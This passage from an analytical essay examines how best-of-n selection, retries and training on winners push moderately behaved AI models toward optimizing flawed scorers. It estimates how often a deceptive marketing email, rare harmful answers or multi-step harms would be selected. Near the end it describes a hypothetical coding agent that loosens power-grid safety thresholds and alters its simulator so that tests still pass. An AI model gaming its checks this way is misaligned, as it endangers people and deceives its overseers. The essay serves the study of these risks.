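A wider spread is the opposite of what stronger optimization would produce, and the loss of focus in the zebra puzzles also looks like error. The reliance on sleep and stress in the grades task, however, pushes predictions in a consistent direction. A few examples corrected this reliance for most models, which suggests a mistaken belief about what predicts grades rather than the pursuit of some other goal.

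Distraction and familiar wording come closest to optimizing a flawed internal standard. Gema and colleagues noticed attempts in the traces to use every piece of information in the prompt. In most textbook problems every number matters, so a model could learn to treat using everything as a sign that a solution is correct. In the fruit question, relying on that sign leads to the wrong answer, and longer reasoning gives the model more opportunities to rely on it. This would be extremal Goodhart inside the model. The explanation is a guess, but a developer could test it by training a model on problems full of irrelevant information and checking whether the decline disappears.

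### Reasoning past the right answer

An effective internal verifier should at least recognize a correct answer once the trace contains one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Thinking Past the Answer*, using open models that answer questions about images. They cut each trace after every line, made the model answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was right.

On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions with images, the model VL-Rethinker scored 70.5 per cent without reasoning and 73.0 per cent with its usual reasoning. It would have scored 84.9 per cent if it had always stopped at its first correct answer. So on 11.9 per cent of questions, the model reached a correct answer during its reasoning but ended with a wrong one.

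That 84.9 per cent is a form of coverage. A model that kept switching between four options would also be right at some point, with nothing to make it stop there. Caldarella and colleagues reply that models lost correct answers more often on open-ended questions (24 per cent) than on multiple-choice ones (11 per cent), although chance hits should be rarer on open-ended questions. This supports their view, but the open-ended questions may also have been harder.

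Common methods for shortening traces cut redundant reasoning by up to half but did not reduce how often models abandoned correct answers. Stopping at the right point requires identifying the correct answer, which is the same problem a verifier has to solve.

Other studies also find that longer reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) finds that performance starts to fall at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy rises with reasoning length and then falls, partly because models fail to recognize a correct answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) concludes that longer reasoning doesn't reliably help with factual questions. It suggests that reasoning often changes whether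 a model attempts an answer, which changes how often it makes things up.

Ghosal and colleagues propose dividing the tokens that one long trace would use among several shorter traces and taking a majority vote. With 16,000 tokens, this gave up to 22 per cent higher accuracy than extending one trace. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) proposes Min-Seek, a method for making a single long trace more stable.

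It is unclear how far these problems persist in the strongest models of 2026. Hägele and colleagues tested proprietary models from 2025, and Caldarella and colleagues tested only open ones. Scale alone may not solve the problem. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made less scattered errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the share of error due to variance stayed the same or rose. Running the counting and shutdown questions on a current model at several reasoning lengths would be a simple first check.

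### Rewarding the reasoning itself

Fan and colleagues changed the training instead of the length. They started from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which answers questions about speech, music and other sounds, and which did worse with reasoning than without it. Their method, CESAR, rewards correct answers and the required format, as before, but also rewards features of the trace:

- Consistency: the trace shares words with the question and with the final answer.
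- Structure: the trace contains signs of orderly argument, logical connectives and technical terms about audio.
- Brevity: the reward falls steadily as the trace gets longer.

The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test questions.

| Training | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.6% | 65.2% | −3.4 points |
| Reward for the answer and format only (Ke-Omni-R) | 74.5% | 74.6% | +0.1 points |
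| CESAR | 73.7% | 77.1% | +3.4 points |

Rewarding correct answers had already stopped reasoning from hurting accuracy, and CESAR made reasoning improve it. Not all of the improvement comes from the new rewards, because Fan and colleagues also reworded the training questions to make them more varied. Reasoning traces were limited to about 250 tokens, and accuracy peaked at 35 to 40, so the study provides little evidence about models that reason for thousands of tokens.

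Rewards for the reasoning trace are also proxies. A model could earn part of CESAR's reward by repeating words from the question and adding "therefore", even if its reasoning was unsound. The reward for correct answers has five times the weight of any other, which should limit this, but it doesn't help on tasks where nobody can check the answer. For the boot email, a developer would have to score how good the reasoning looks, and training would then optimize the trace against an imperfect scorer.

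## How much selection AI products apply

AI products seem to use far fewer drafts per request than the experiments described so far, which drew up to 60,000. The clearest disclosures from late 2026 list 4 or 16. Picking the best of 4 independent drafts gives a KL divergence of at most 0.6 nats, and picking the best of 16 gives at most 1.8. But in the products with those numbers, a model reads the drafts and writes a new answer instead of picking one, and the KL formula doesn't cover that. The developers' descriptions of several other well-known modes don't include a number.

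### Ordinary chat

Someone who types a question into a chatbot probably gets a single draw from the policy, so n is 1 and the divergence is zero. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from November 2026, lists thinking levels from Instant to Extra High, which set how much the model thinks before answering, and mentions no parallel attempts at those levels. This is consistent with a single draw, but OpenAI doesn't state outright that these levels produce only one answer. The divergence here is measured from the policy at the chosen thinking level, since longer reasoning changes the policy itself.

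### Paid modes that work in parallel

OpenAI, Google and xAI all sell modes that follow several lines of reasoning at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes the pro version of GPT-5 as the ordinary GPT-5 thinking model with "parallel test time compute", and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro the same way. Neither description gives the number of attempts or explains how they become one answer. The current top setting in ChatGPT is GPT-6 Pro, which runs on the GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI recommends it for difficult tasks on its help page but doesn't explain there how it works.

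OpenAI discloses more about "ultra", a setting for GPT-5.6 that coordinates four agents in parallel by default. OpenAI also tested versions with 16. According to its developer guide, a primary agent delegates tasks to the others and combines their output. If each agent researches a different part of the question, the primary agent is not choosing among rival answers.

xAI lets developers run its Grok 4.20 model with 4 or 16 agents, according to its developer documentation, *Multi Agent*. The agents discuss the request, and a leader agent writes the final answer. By default, the customer receives only the leader's answer and tool calls, so an outsider can't see what the leader left out.

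xAI's earlier Grok 4 Heavy sounds closer to selection. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* quotes xAI as saying that several independent agents work in parallel and then cross-evaluate their outputs. Elon Musk likewise said that the agents work independently and then compare their work, according to Built In's *With Grok 4, Elon Musk Promises a Smarter, More Capable AI*. "Several" is the only number in these accounts.

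Google is equally vague about Deep Think. *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* describes a model that generates many ideas at once and may revise or combine them before it answers. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) adds that reinforcement learning is part of the method, so the model may have learned for itself how to choose among ideas. Google describes the Gemini 3 version in similar terms.

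| Mode | Candidates per request | How they become one answer | KL bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT | Apparently 1 | No choice to make | 0 |
| GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 ultra | 4 by default | A primary agent merges them | None (0.6 for picking one of 4) |
| Grok 4 Heavy | "Several" | Agents compare their work | Unknown |
| Grok 4.20 multi-agent | 4 or 16 | A leader agent merges them | None (0.6 or 1.8 for picking one) |
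| Gemini Deep Think | "Many ideas" | The model revises or combines them | None |

The n-fold bound holds only if the system returns one of the drafts, so merging removes it. A leader agent writes a new answer with the other agents' work in its prompt. Suppose 16 agents each draft the boot email, and one uses the subject line "Problem with your order". A click predictor would pick that draft. A leader agent might drop it as misleading, but it might also put that subject line on another agent's honest email, producing something the model would almost never write alone. So merging could make the result more or less extreme than best-of-16. A developer could test this by giving the same saved drafts to a leader and to a scorer, then counting how often each result is deceptive.

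The missing numbers matter for safety testing because OpenAI generally treats the results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro. It tests Pro separately when it judges that the setting could materially change a risk. Before other safeguards, an estimated 0.056 per cent of the ordinary model's conversation turns contain potential harassment violations. If Pro picked one of 16 independent answers, its rate could reach at most 0.9 per cent, and only if the scorer always ranked a violation highest. If Pro merges answers, this limit does not apply.

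### Several attempts at a piece of code

Programmers can also have a tool attempt the same change several times. Someone who reads eight versions of a fix and keeps the best has applied best-of-8, which gives at most 1.2 nats. The limit is the same if a model chooses, or if a test suite removes the failures first, because no method of picking one of eight independent attempts is more selective than strictly ranking them and keeping the top one.

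The count can be misleading if each attempt is itself a retry loop. Eight agents that each revise their code 20 times produce 160 versions, and every revision depends on the failures before it. Choosing among the eight final versions can make any given result at most 8 times as likely as it would be from a single loop.

Ultra is one of the few modes with figures on programming work. AlgeriaTech, a news site, reports that using four agents raised GPT-5.6's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, from 88.8 to 91.9 per cent and took about four times as many tokens. That removes a little over a quarter of the failures. These figures don't show how much of the gain came from selection, since the agents may also have helped by splitting up the work.

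### Benchmark scores and shipped products

Some published scores come from much heavier selection than customers get. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8 per cent on GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Researchers used the equivalent of 256 independent samples, allowed up to 64,000 tokens of thinking, and had a learned scoring model choose the answer. Best-of-256 selection gives a KL divergence of at most 4.5 nats from the model's unselected outputs. Customers couldn't use parallel sampling in the model that Anthropic sold.

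The 4.5 nats apply to whole texts, including the reasoning. GPQA is multiple choice, so the final answers can change much less. Choosing among 256 emails is much more likely to produce a strange result.

According to Weights & Biases' *Evaluating Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, Grok 3 scored 84.6 per cent on GPQA with a majority vote of 64 samples. Best-of-64 selection can move a model's outputs up to 3.2 nats of KL divergence from their original distribution, but a majority vote makes rare answers even less likely.

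Google's first Deep Think release also differed from the related model that reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which took hours over hard problems (Willison, 2025, *Deep Think in the Gemini app*). The subscriber version was faster and reached bronze level in Google's own tests. It may have used fewer lines of reasoning, shorter ones, or both.

OpenAI published *GPT-6 Astra*'s highest score at any effort setting on each benchmark and warned that results might differ slightly from those in ChatGPT. Reporting the highest score is also selection, although it changes the published figure, not the answers customers receive. If five settings were equally good and each measurement had random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score would be about 1.2 points too high on average.

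### The Erdős problems

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a much more expensive search. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, gave five models one attempt at each of 68 unsolved mathematical statements associated with Paul Erdős. The models had to prove or disprove each statement in the proof language Lean. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an agent kept going until a proof passed or it had spent $300 or worked for 72 hours.

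A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then ran Astra again with larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 problems at a cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for its fixed-budget run.

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
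| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The project cost over $220,000, but none of the solved problems took more than six attempts, and Epoch AI tried most of the others two to five times. Picking one of six attempts gives at most 1.0 nats of selection. By that measure, the project selected no more strongly than a shop that asks for six emails and sends the best.

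The three extra solutions also seem to come more from longer attempts than from additional ones. All four successful attempts on problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, so the fixed budget would have cut them all short. The 14 successful attempts together cost at most about $5,400, and nearly all the rest of the money went on failed attempts.

Writing a proof in a form that Lean accepts can also take up a large part of a budget. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, with an 18-page proof in ordinary language. The later Lean version had 1.2 million lines of code because it had to include a proof of a deep result that Lean's library lacked.

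Each attempt is itself a retry loop, so the number of attempts understates the amount of selection. Epoch AI has published transcripts of some of the solutions, and a researcher could use them to count how many candidate proofs the agent checked before one passed.

Strong selection is much less worrying here than with a click predictor, because a proof has to pass a checker built to resist cheating. The checker compares the statement with a trusted copy and rejects extra axioms. It can't check whether the trusted copy expresses what Erdős meant. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, checked this himself for the 18 statements that an AI system had translated into Lean.

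Selection is harder to estimate when a company announces only its successes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that announcements of AI results in mathematics often leave out the number of attempts and the cost. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a proof took three attempts or three thousand. The proof is valid either way, but finding it in three would show a much more capable model.

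### Selection by people

Even when a product draws only one answer per request, its users can apply selection themselves. Someone who regenerates an email six times and chooses among all seven versions applies up to 1.1 nats of selection.

People sharing AI outputs can select from far more candidates than any product mode does. Suppose 10,000 shops each ask for one boot email and send it unselected, and a trade newsletter prints the one with the highest click rate. The newsletter has applied best-of-10,000, or up to 8.2 nats of selection. If one draft in 1,000 uses "Problem with your order", about ten shops will have sent it, so the newsletter will probably print a deceptive email. If readers copy it, the email spreads even though each shop used the model at n = 1. For the same reason, striking screenshots are a poor guide to what a model usually writes.

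Developers also select when they test versions of a model on users and release the one that does best. Such a test compares averages, so it mostly favours traits that appear in many answers, such as agreement with users' views, which people tended to prefer in the experiments on flattery. A large enough test can also favour rare behaviour. Suppose 4 per cent of recipients click on ordinary emails and 20 per cent click on deceptive ones. A version that writes a deceptive email once in 1,000 drafts would average 4.016 per cent, and one that does so once in 100 would average 4.16 per cent. With around 300,000 emails per version, a test would usually detect that difference and favour the second version.

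Choosing between two versions changes the policy for every user and request, even though it applies at most 0.2 nats of selection. The winner is often the starting point for the next version, and selection then compounds over releases, as it does in training on winners. The n-fold limit applies to how often a developer's process would produce a given version, so a single choice can still make deceptive emails ten times as common.

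### What keeps n small

Cost is the most obvious limit on selection. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra. If a boot email and its reasoning take 2,000 tokens, each draft costs 10 cents, not counting the prompt or scoring. Sixteen drafts cost $1.60, and 60,000 cost $6,000. A shop with a large mailing list might pay for 1,000 drafts, but hardly anyone would pay for 1,000 answers to an ordinary question.

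Subscription prices reflect this cost. Grok 4 Heavy cost $300 a month at launch, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), and Google sold Deep Think only with its $250 plan. ChatGPT offers GPT-6 Pro to businesses and on plans costing $100 or $200 a month, but limits its use. OpenAI switches users on the $200 plan to a lesser model when they reach the weekly limit. Free users get no Pro model. xAI bills developers for the tokens of all the agents, including those whose work the customer never sees.

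Delay limits some methods more than others. Independent drafts can run at the same time, so 16 drafts take about as long as the slowest one. Revising and combining them adds time. InfoQ (2025) reports that Deep Think's long reasoning time makes it unsuitable for interactive chat. By contrast, OpenAI advertises ultra as a way to get results sooner on demanding tasks, which makes sense if the agents divide the work.

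Further attempts also bring diminishing returns, even when a checker can recognize a success. On SRE-Bench, where a model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 per cent of tasks in one attempt and 68.7 per cent within four. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, it would have solved about 96 per cent within four, but it kept failing many of the same tasks. GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0 to 99.2 per cent, so a better model can benefit from retries on tasks it can almost solve. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) also specifies four runs per problem for a collection of unsolved problems with automatic checks.

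Falling token prices weaken the cost limit. The table shows the effect if the shop keeps spending $1.60 per email and the click predictor always ranks the deceptive email first.

| Price per million output tokens | Drafts for $1.60 | KL bound (nats) | Expected top score (standard deviations above the mean) | Chance of sending the deceptive email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 16 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.6% |
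| $5 | 160 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 15% |
| $0.50 | 1,600 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 80% |

At $0.50, the deceptive email has become the usual result. A developer who wants better answers could reasonably spend the savings on a larger model, longer reasoning or a better scorer instead of more drafts. But companies also use extra computation to run more agents, as Ultra and Grok's 16-agent setting show. If the shop's software generates as many drafts as its budget allows, the risk will rise without anyone having decided to accept it.

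## What a moderate policy still protects once selection is added

A moderate policy can still make a large difference once selection is added, although the argument that selection restores maximization concludes that it protects little. A fair test changes only the policy. Suppose the boot shop picks the best of 16 drafts with a click predictor that always ranks "Problem with your order" first. The original policy writes that email once in 1,000 drafts, so the shop sends it 1.6 per cent of the time. After four rounds of training on its own best-of-4 winners, the policy writes it 23 per cent of the time, and the shop sends it 98 per cent of the time. In other cases, the protection depends mainly on whether the scorer ranks the harmful output highly and on how many separate steps the harm requires.

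### Harm that the scorer does not favour

If harmful outputs are spread evenly over the scores, best-of-n returns them as often as sampling a single draft does. If they are spread evenly over only the lower half of the scores, each extra draft halves the chance that one is selected. Harmful outputs are then 8 times rarer with four drafts than with one, and about 33,000 times rarer with 16.

For harm of this kind, the volume of use matters much more than selection. If one answer in a million is harmful, a billion answers will include about 1,000 harmful ones even without selection.

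In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The model rated 0.076 per cent of them as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy against them. If there were 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would fall into this category. The rating measures potential rather than actual harm, but 0.048 per cent of conversations contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief.

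The same study tested whether selection would make Claude more likely to undermine the user's judgement, for instance by making a moral decision for them. The researchers assembled 360 artificial conversations that invited this, drew 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and applied best-of-n with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The share of undermining responses barely changed as n grew.

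Sharma and colleagues compared the real reward model with two artificial scorers. One picked an undermining response whenever there was one, and the other did so only when every draft was undermining. If half of all drafts are undermining, then with four drafts the first would return an undermining response 94 per cent of the time and the second 6 per cent. The real reward model was close to neutral for this harm, but other scorers may not be. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, so a scorer trained directly on those ratings might favour them.

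Volume also makes rare harms hard to find in advance, because developers test with hundreds or thousands of requests and then serve billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a way to estimate what more requests would reveal. They measure each test request's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then extrapolate from how the highest probabilities grow with the number of requests.

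The method fits a straight line between the logarithm of the number of requests and −log(−log p), where p is the elicitation probability, so each tenfold increase in requests multiplies log p by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The factor is then two-thirds, and the method predicts a chance of about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 requests and about 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

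Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 requests from a sample of 900, 86 per cent of their predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also found that the total risk can be high even if each request carries little risk. For example, if 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent.

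The forecasts assume that real requests resemble the test requests, an assumption that fails if users change their wording in response to refusals. The experiments covered increases of at most a thousandfold, so a forecast for billions of requests would be a longer extrapolation than any tested.

### Harm that the scorer ranks first

If the scorer ranks a harmful output above everything else, best-of-n returns it whenever it appears among the drafts. If a single draft has probability p of being that output, the chance of returning it reaches 50 per cent at about 0.69/p drafts and 95 per cent at about 3/p.

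| Probability in one draft | Chance with 16 drafts | Drafts for a 1% chance | Drafts for a 50% chance | Drafts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 10 | 690 | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 62,500 | 10,000 | 690,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 62.5 million | 10 million | 690 million | 3 billion |

The second row's halfway point takes 690,000 drafts. At the 10 cents per draft estimated earlier for the boot email, that would cost $69,000, so no shop would reach it by accident. With the 4 or 16 drafts that products disclose, a one-in-a-million output stays very unlikely for any one user. Over a billion uses, however, best-of-16 could increase the number of harmful answers from 1,000 to 16,000.

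How much selection can add to the risk of a harmful answer depends on how that risk is spread across requests, as well as on its average. The table compares two policies that each produce one harmful answer in a million on average. The first carries the same risk on every request, while the second has a 10 per cent chance of a harmful answer on one request in 100,000 and no chance on the rest. The table assumes that the scorer always ranks a harmful answer first.

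| Drafts per request | Harmful answers per billion uses, risk spread evenly | Harmful answers per billion uses, risk concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 16 | 16,000 | 8,100 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 632 million | 10,000 |

Concentration limits the total number of failures, since only 10,000 of the billion requests can go wrong. But for the people who send those requests, the risk rises from 10 per cent to 81 per cent with 16 drafts, and the policy was not moderate even before selection. Jones and colleagues note that most of the risk often lies in the requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. A low average can hide these requests, so a developer who plans to add selection should look for them first.

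A user who wants a harmful answer can also act as the scorer. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of producing one, a user who keeps resending the request has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one in 100 attempts and a 95 per cent chance in 300. Limiting n inside the product doesn't prevent this, even if the product generates only one answer per request. Only making harmful answers less likely under the policy, adding a filter or limiting attempts would help.

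### Harm that takes many steps

Some harm requires a sequence of actions. Suppose an agent does damage only if it takes ten particular steps in order, and each step has the same probability once the earlier ones have happened. The table compares picking the best of 16 complete plans with picking the best of 16 candidates at every step. It assumes the scorer always ranks the harmful option first.

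| Probability of each step | One unselected plan | Best of 16 complete plans | Best of 16 at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 625 million | 13% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10^20 | 1 in 6 × 10^18 | 1 in 190 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10^30 | 1 in 6 × 10^28 | 1 in 10^18 |

In the first row, a system choosing among complete plans would need about 1.4 billion of them to reach the same 13 per cent. When a system builds an answer step by step and selects at every step, the effects of selection compound, and here they remove most of the protection.

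The effect of a moderate policy also compounds over many steps. If the policy is ten times less likely to take each step of a dangerous plan, the chance of completing the plan with selection at every step falls from 13 per cent to 1 in 190 million. Training that makes each dangerous step rarer can therefore reduce the chance of a long plan far more than the chance of a single bad email.

The scorer also has to favour every step of the route. If it ranks only the last step first and scores the other nine the same as their alternatives, choosing at every step raises the chance in the first row only about eightfold, to 1 in 1.2 billion. A scorer that rates each step on its own may well score harmless-looking preparations the same as the alternatives. A scorer that estimates eventual success is more likely to favour them, because they lead to a high final score. Such estimates helped search on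 the reasoning problems described earlier, but if the final score is flawed, they can guide the search towards the harm.

A long plan may require only one improbable choice. For example, a model might adopt the role of a deceptive AI once in a million drafts, but then almost always carry out the rest of the plan. In that case, a moderate policy protects against the whole plan no better than against a single output that is equally rare.

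### Turner's case against searching for the highest evaluation

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people shouldn't build an AI that aims to find the plan an evaluator rates highest. Any realistic evaluator has flaws, so some possible plans would get enormous ratings they don't deserve, and searching all plans for the highest rating amounts to searching for those plans. An AI built this way to make diamonds would aim for high predictions of diamonds instead of actual diamonds. Turner was about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train an evaluator that can withstand an AI of equal intelligence, and about 90 per cent confident that this holds even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter.

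Turner's alternative is an agent whose own values shape which plans it considers. He imagines two schoolchildren. One cares only about doing what his mother would rate as hard work, so he has a reason to find ways of fooling her. The other cares about working hard. On his way into school, the second child notices that talking about a video game will distract him in class, so he changes the subject to mathematics and walks away. He compares options and predicts their results, but he never looks for the plan that would make him overrate his own effort. Turner expects a sensible agent to avoid such plans for the same reason that it avoids being cheated.

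Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that the argument was really aimed at a simple, fixed evaluator facing an enormous range of plans. An evaluator could also consider whether a plan seems suspicious, and its designers could update it. He also doubted that giving an AI its own values removes the problem. If the AI's idea of a diamond differs from the programmer's, it may fill the world with something the programmer doesn't recognize as diamonds. The programmer would see an exploited flaw where the AI sees a clever success, so the conflict remains even without a separate evaluator.

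Turner attributed part of the disagreement to unclear writing. He clarified that he objects to an agent pursuing a high rating as its main or only goal, not to someone thinking of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picking the one that sounds most fun.

Other readers pressed different points:

- One pointed out that planning may be too useful for developers to give up, so someone will have to make it safe. Turner answered that he had no objection to planning as such.
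- Another expected an AI that searches for the highest rating to outcompete one that doesn't. Turner thinks the opposite, because the searching AI has to spend effort protecting its evaluator from its own search.
- The same discussion raised the case of people, who consider few plans and still fall for scams and cults. An AI as capable as a whole society might need to search as much as a society does, and would meet as many dangerous ideas. Turner accepted that people sometimes fall for such ideas and raised his estimate of how common they are.
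- A proposal to replace the strict maximum with a softer random choice drew the reply that this changes little when one option scores vastly higher than the rest. The same is true of soft best-of-n with unbounded scores.

Best-of-n from a trained policy has features of both of Turner's cases. The system uses an evaluator to pick the highest-rated option, but the model that proposes the options doesn't optimize them for that evaluator. It writes each boot email as it would if nobody scored it. With a handful of drafts, the system resembles the person choosing among five plans for the day.

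However, the shop's software lacks one protection that Turner's agent has, the ability to notice that a way of searching is likely to mislead it and stop. If a draft scores too high on the click predictor by chance, the software keeps it. As n approaches the number of drafts that usually includes the deceptive email, the system does what Turner warns against, even though the policy has no intention to deceive.

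Information about the scorer moves the system further toward being a maximizer. An agent that reads why its code failed can revise the code to fit the check, and a model trained on the winners learns to write what scores well. In both cases the policy starts to adapt to the scorer, so its original moderation is a weaker guide to what it will propose next.

### Armstrong's satisficer and the operator who adds selection

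Turner's agent avoids a dangerous search because of what it values, but a satisficer may have no such reason to avoid one. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong gives the example of an agent that wants an expected nine paperclips and is content once it is 90 per cent sure of having built ten.

Suppose this agent could either build the ten paperclips itself or create a maximizer that makes as many as possible. Both options reach the target, so the agent's goal gives it no reason to reject the maximizer, and creating one might even be easier or more reliable. Armstrong later concluded that the real problem with satisficers is that their behaviour is undefined. Here, nothing determines which option the agent picks. One commenter worried about a maximizing helper that carries on after the satisficer has what it wanted.

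An upper limit would give an agent a reason not to build a maximizer. One reader suggested an agent that is satisfied only if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, a range a maximizer would overshoot. A penalty for using resources could have a similar effect.

An operator who adds selection to a moderate policy has a stronger motive than Armstrong's agent, which is merely indifferent to creating a maximizer. The shop has a reason to draw more drafts because it expects more clicks. But it creates something much weaker than Armstrong's maximizer. Best-of-16 can make a bad email at most 16 times as likely, whereas a paperclip maximizer could pursue any plan it found. The shop also pays for each draft and loses customers if the emails deceive them, so it has commercial reasons to limit selection too.

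The comparison suggests that an operator's limit on n serves the same purpose as the upper limit in the paperclip example. But if the model can run programs, that limit doesn't cover the searches those programs perform. Writing a script that tries 1,000 options and keeps the best is ordinary programming, so a coding agent may do it often without behaving unusually. A policy whose actions are moderate can therefore still add strong selection itself. The operator would have to limit both the number of answers it draws from the agent and what the agent's scripts can search over.

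### A model in which maximizing leads to catastrophe

According to Aouad and colleagues, an agent optimizing over a large set of outcomes performs catastrophically with high probability in a 2026 model by Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy. But the theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* concerns how much information about people's true preferences a fixed proxy must contain for a fully capable agent to be safe on average.

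In the model, performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between two baselines. The first is an agent that acts without knowing anything about the world. It is useless but harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays there. The second is an agent that understands the world and maximizes an arbitrary reward. It does much worse because it rearranges everything to suit a goal unrelated to what people want.

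The bound is

bits required ≥ D/a

where a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, taken for the outcome where this chance is highest. D is a KL divergence that grows as the value of maximizing an arbitrary reward approaches zero. It appears because the proxy has to identify safe outcomes, and the division by a appears because most of those outcomes will turn out to be impossible. The proxy therefore needs a long list of alternatives.

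Suppose the threshold is 0.5, maximizing an arbitrary reward gives about 0.001, and a is one in a billion. D is then about 4 bits, and a safe proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte of text. One comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the proxy would need at least 4 billion comparisons. WebGPT's reward model used about 16,000. According to the paper, real cases are likely to be much worse, because specifying one outcome would take terabytes and there would be millions or billions of outcomes to specify.

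Only some of the theorem's assumptions fit best-of-n from a moderate policy:

| Assumption in the model | Best-of-n from a moderate policy |
|---|---|
| The proxy is fixed in advance | Usually true between updates of the scorer |
| The agent knows its environment and picks the best of all possible policies | False, since the system picks one of n drafts |
| The value of one outcome gives no information about another | False for most outputs, since similar emails have similar effects |
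| Which outcomes are possible has nothing to do with how good they are | False, since a moderate policy mostly offers acceptable outputs |

A second theorem relaxes the third assumption by grouping outcomes that have the same value. Marklund and colleagues argue that the amount of information required may still be prohibitive, because whole groups can be as hard to bring about as single outcomes.

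The two situations differ most clearly on the fourth assumption. Suppose the shop replaced its click predictor with a program that gives every distinct email a random score. Whether it generated 16 drafts or 1,000, it would still send a deceptive email about once in 1,000 times, because each draft is equally likely to score highest. An uninformative scorer wastes computation but does no other damage. In the model, maximizing an uninformative reward causes the catastrophe, because nothing restricts the agent to acceptable outcomes.

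The difference would disappear only at an absurdly large n. If the shop drew enough drafts to include every text the model could write, the random scores would pick each text with equal probability, however unlikely the policy was to write it, and nearly all of those texts would be nonsense. At any n a shop could afford, real damage requires a scorer that systematically overrates harmful outputs, and even then a single selection returns them at most n times as often as a single draw from the policy.

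The paper's Goldilocks' Law says that a constrained agent can benefit from an imperfect proxy. This result is closer to best-of-n because the constraint is a penalty for KL divergence from the harmless baseline. But it shows only that a suitable proxy and penalty strength exist, not that a given click predictor is safe at n = 16.

Systems that select repeatedly fit the original assumptions better. The paper's main example is a coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid, with a reward based on the number of outages and the results of simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. A moderate policy would be unlikely to produce that whole scheme in a single draft, but an agent that works on the grid for months has many more chances to assemble it, as it learns how its changes affect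 the score and builds on the ones that raise it.

Marklund and colleagues leave open how far their theorem applies to models trained with reinforcement learning, stopped early and then deployed unchanged. Such a model doesn't explicitly maximize anything while in use. An operator who adds best-of-n gives the system an explicit objective again, but only for choosing among the outputs the frozen model proposes, and the theorem doesn't cover that combination.
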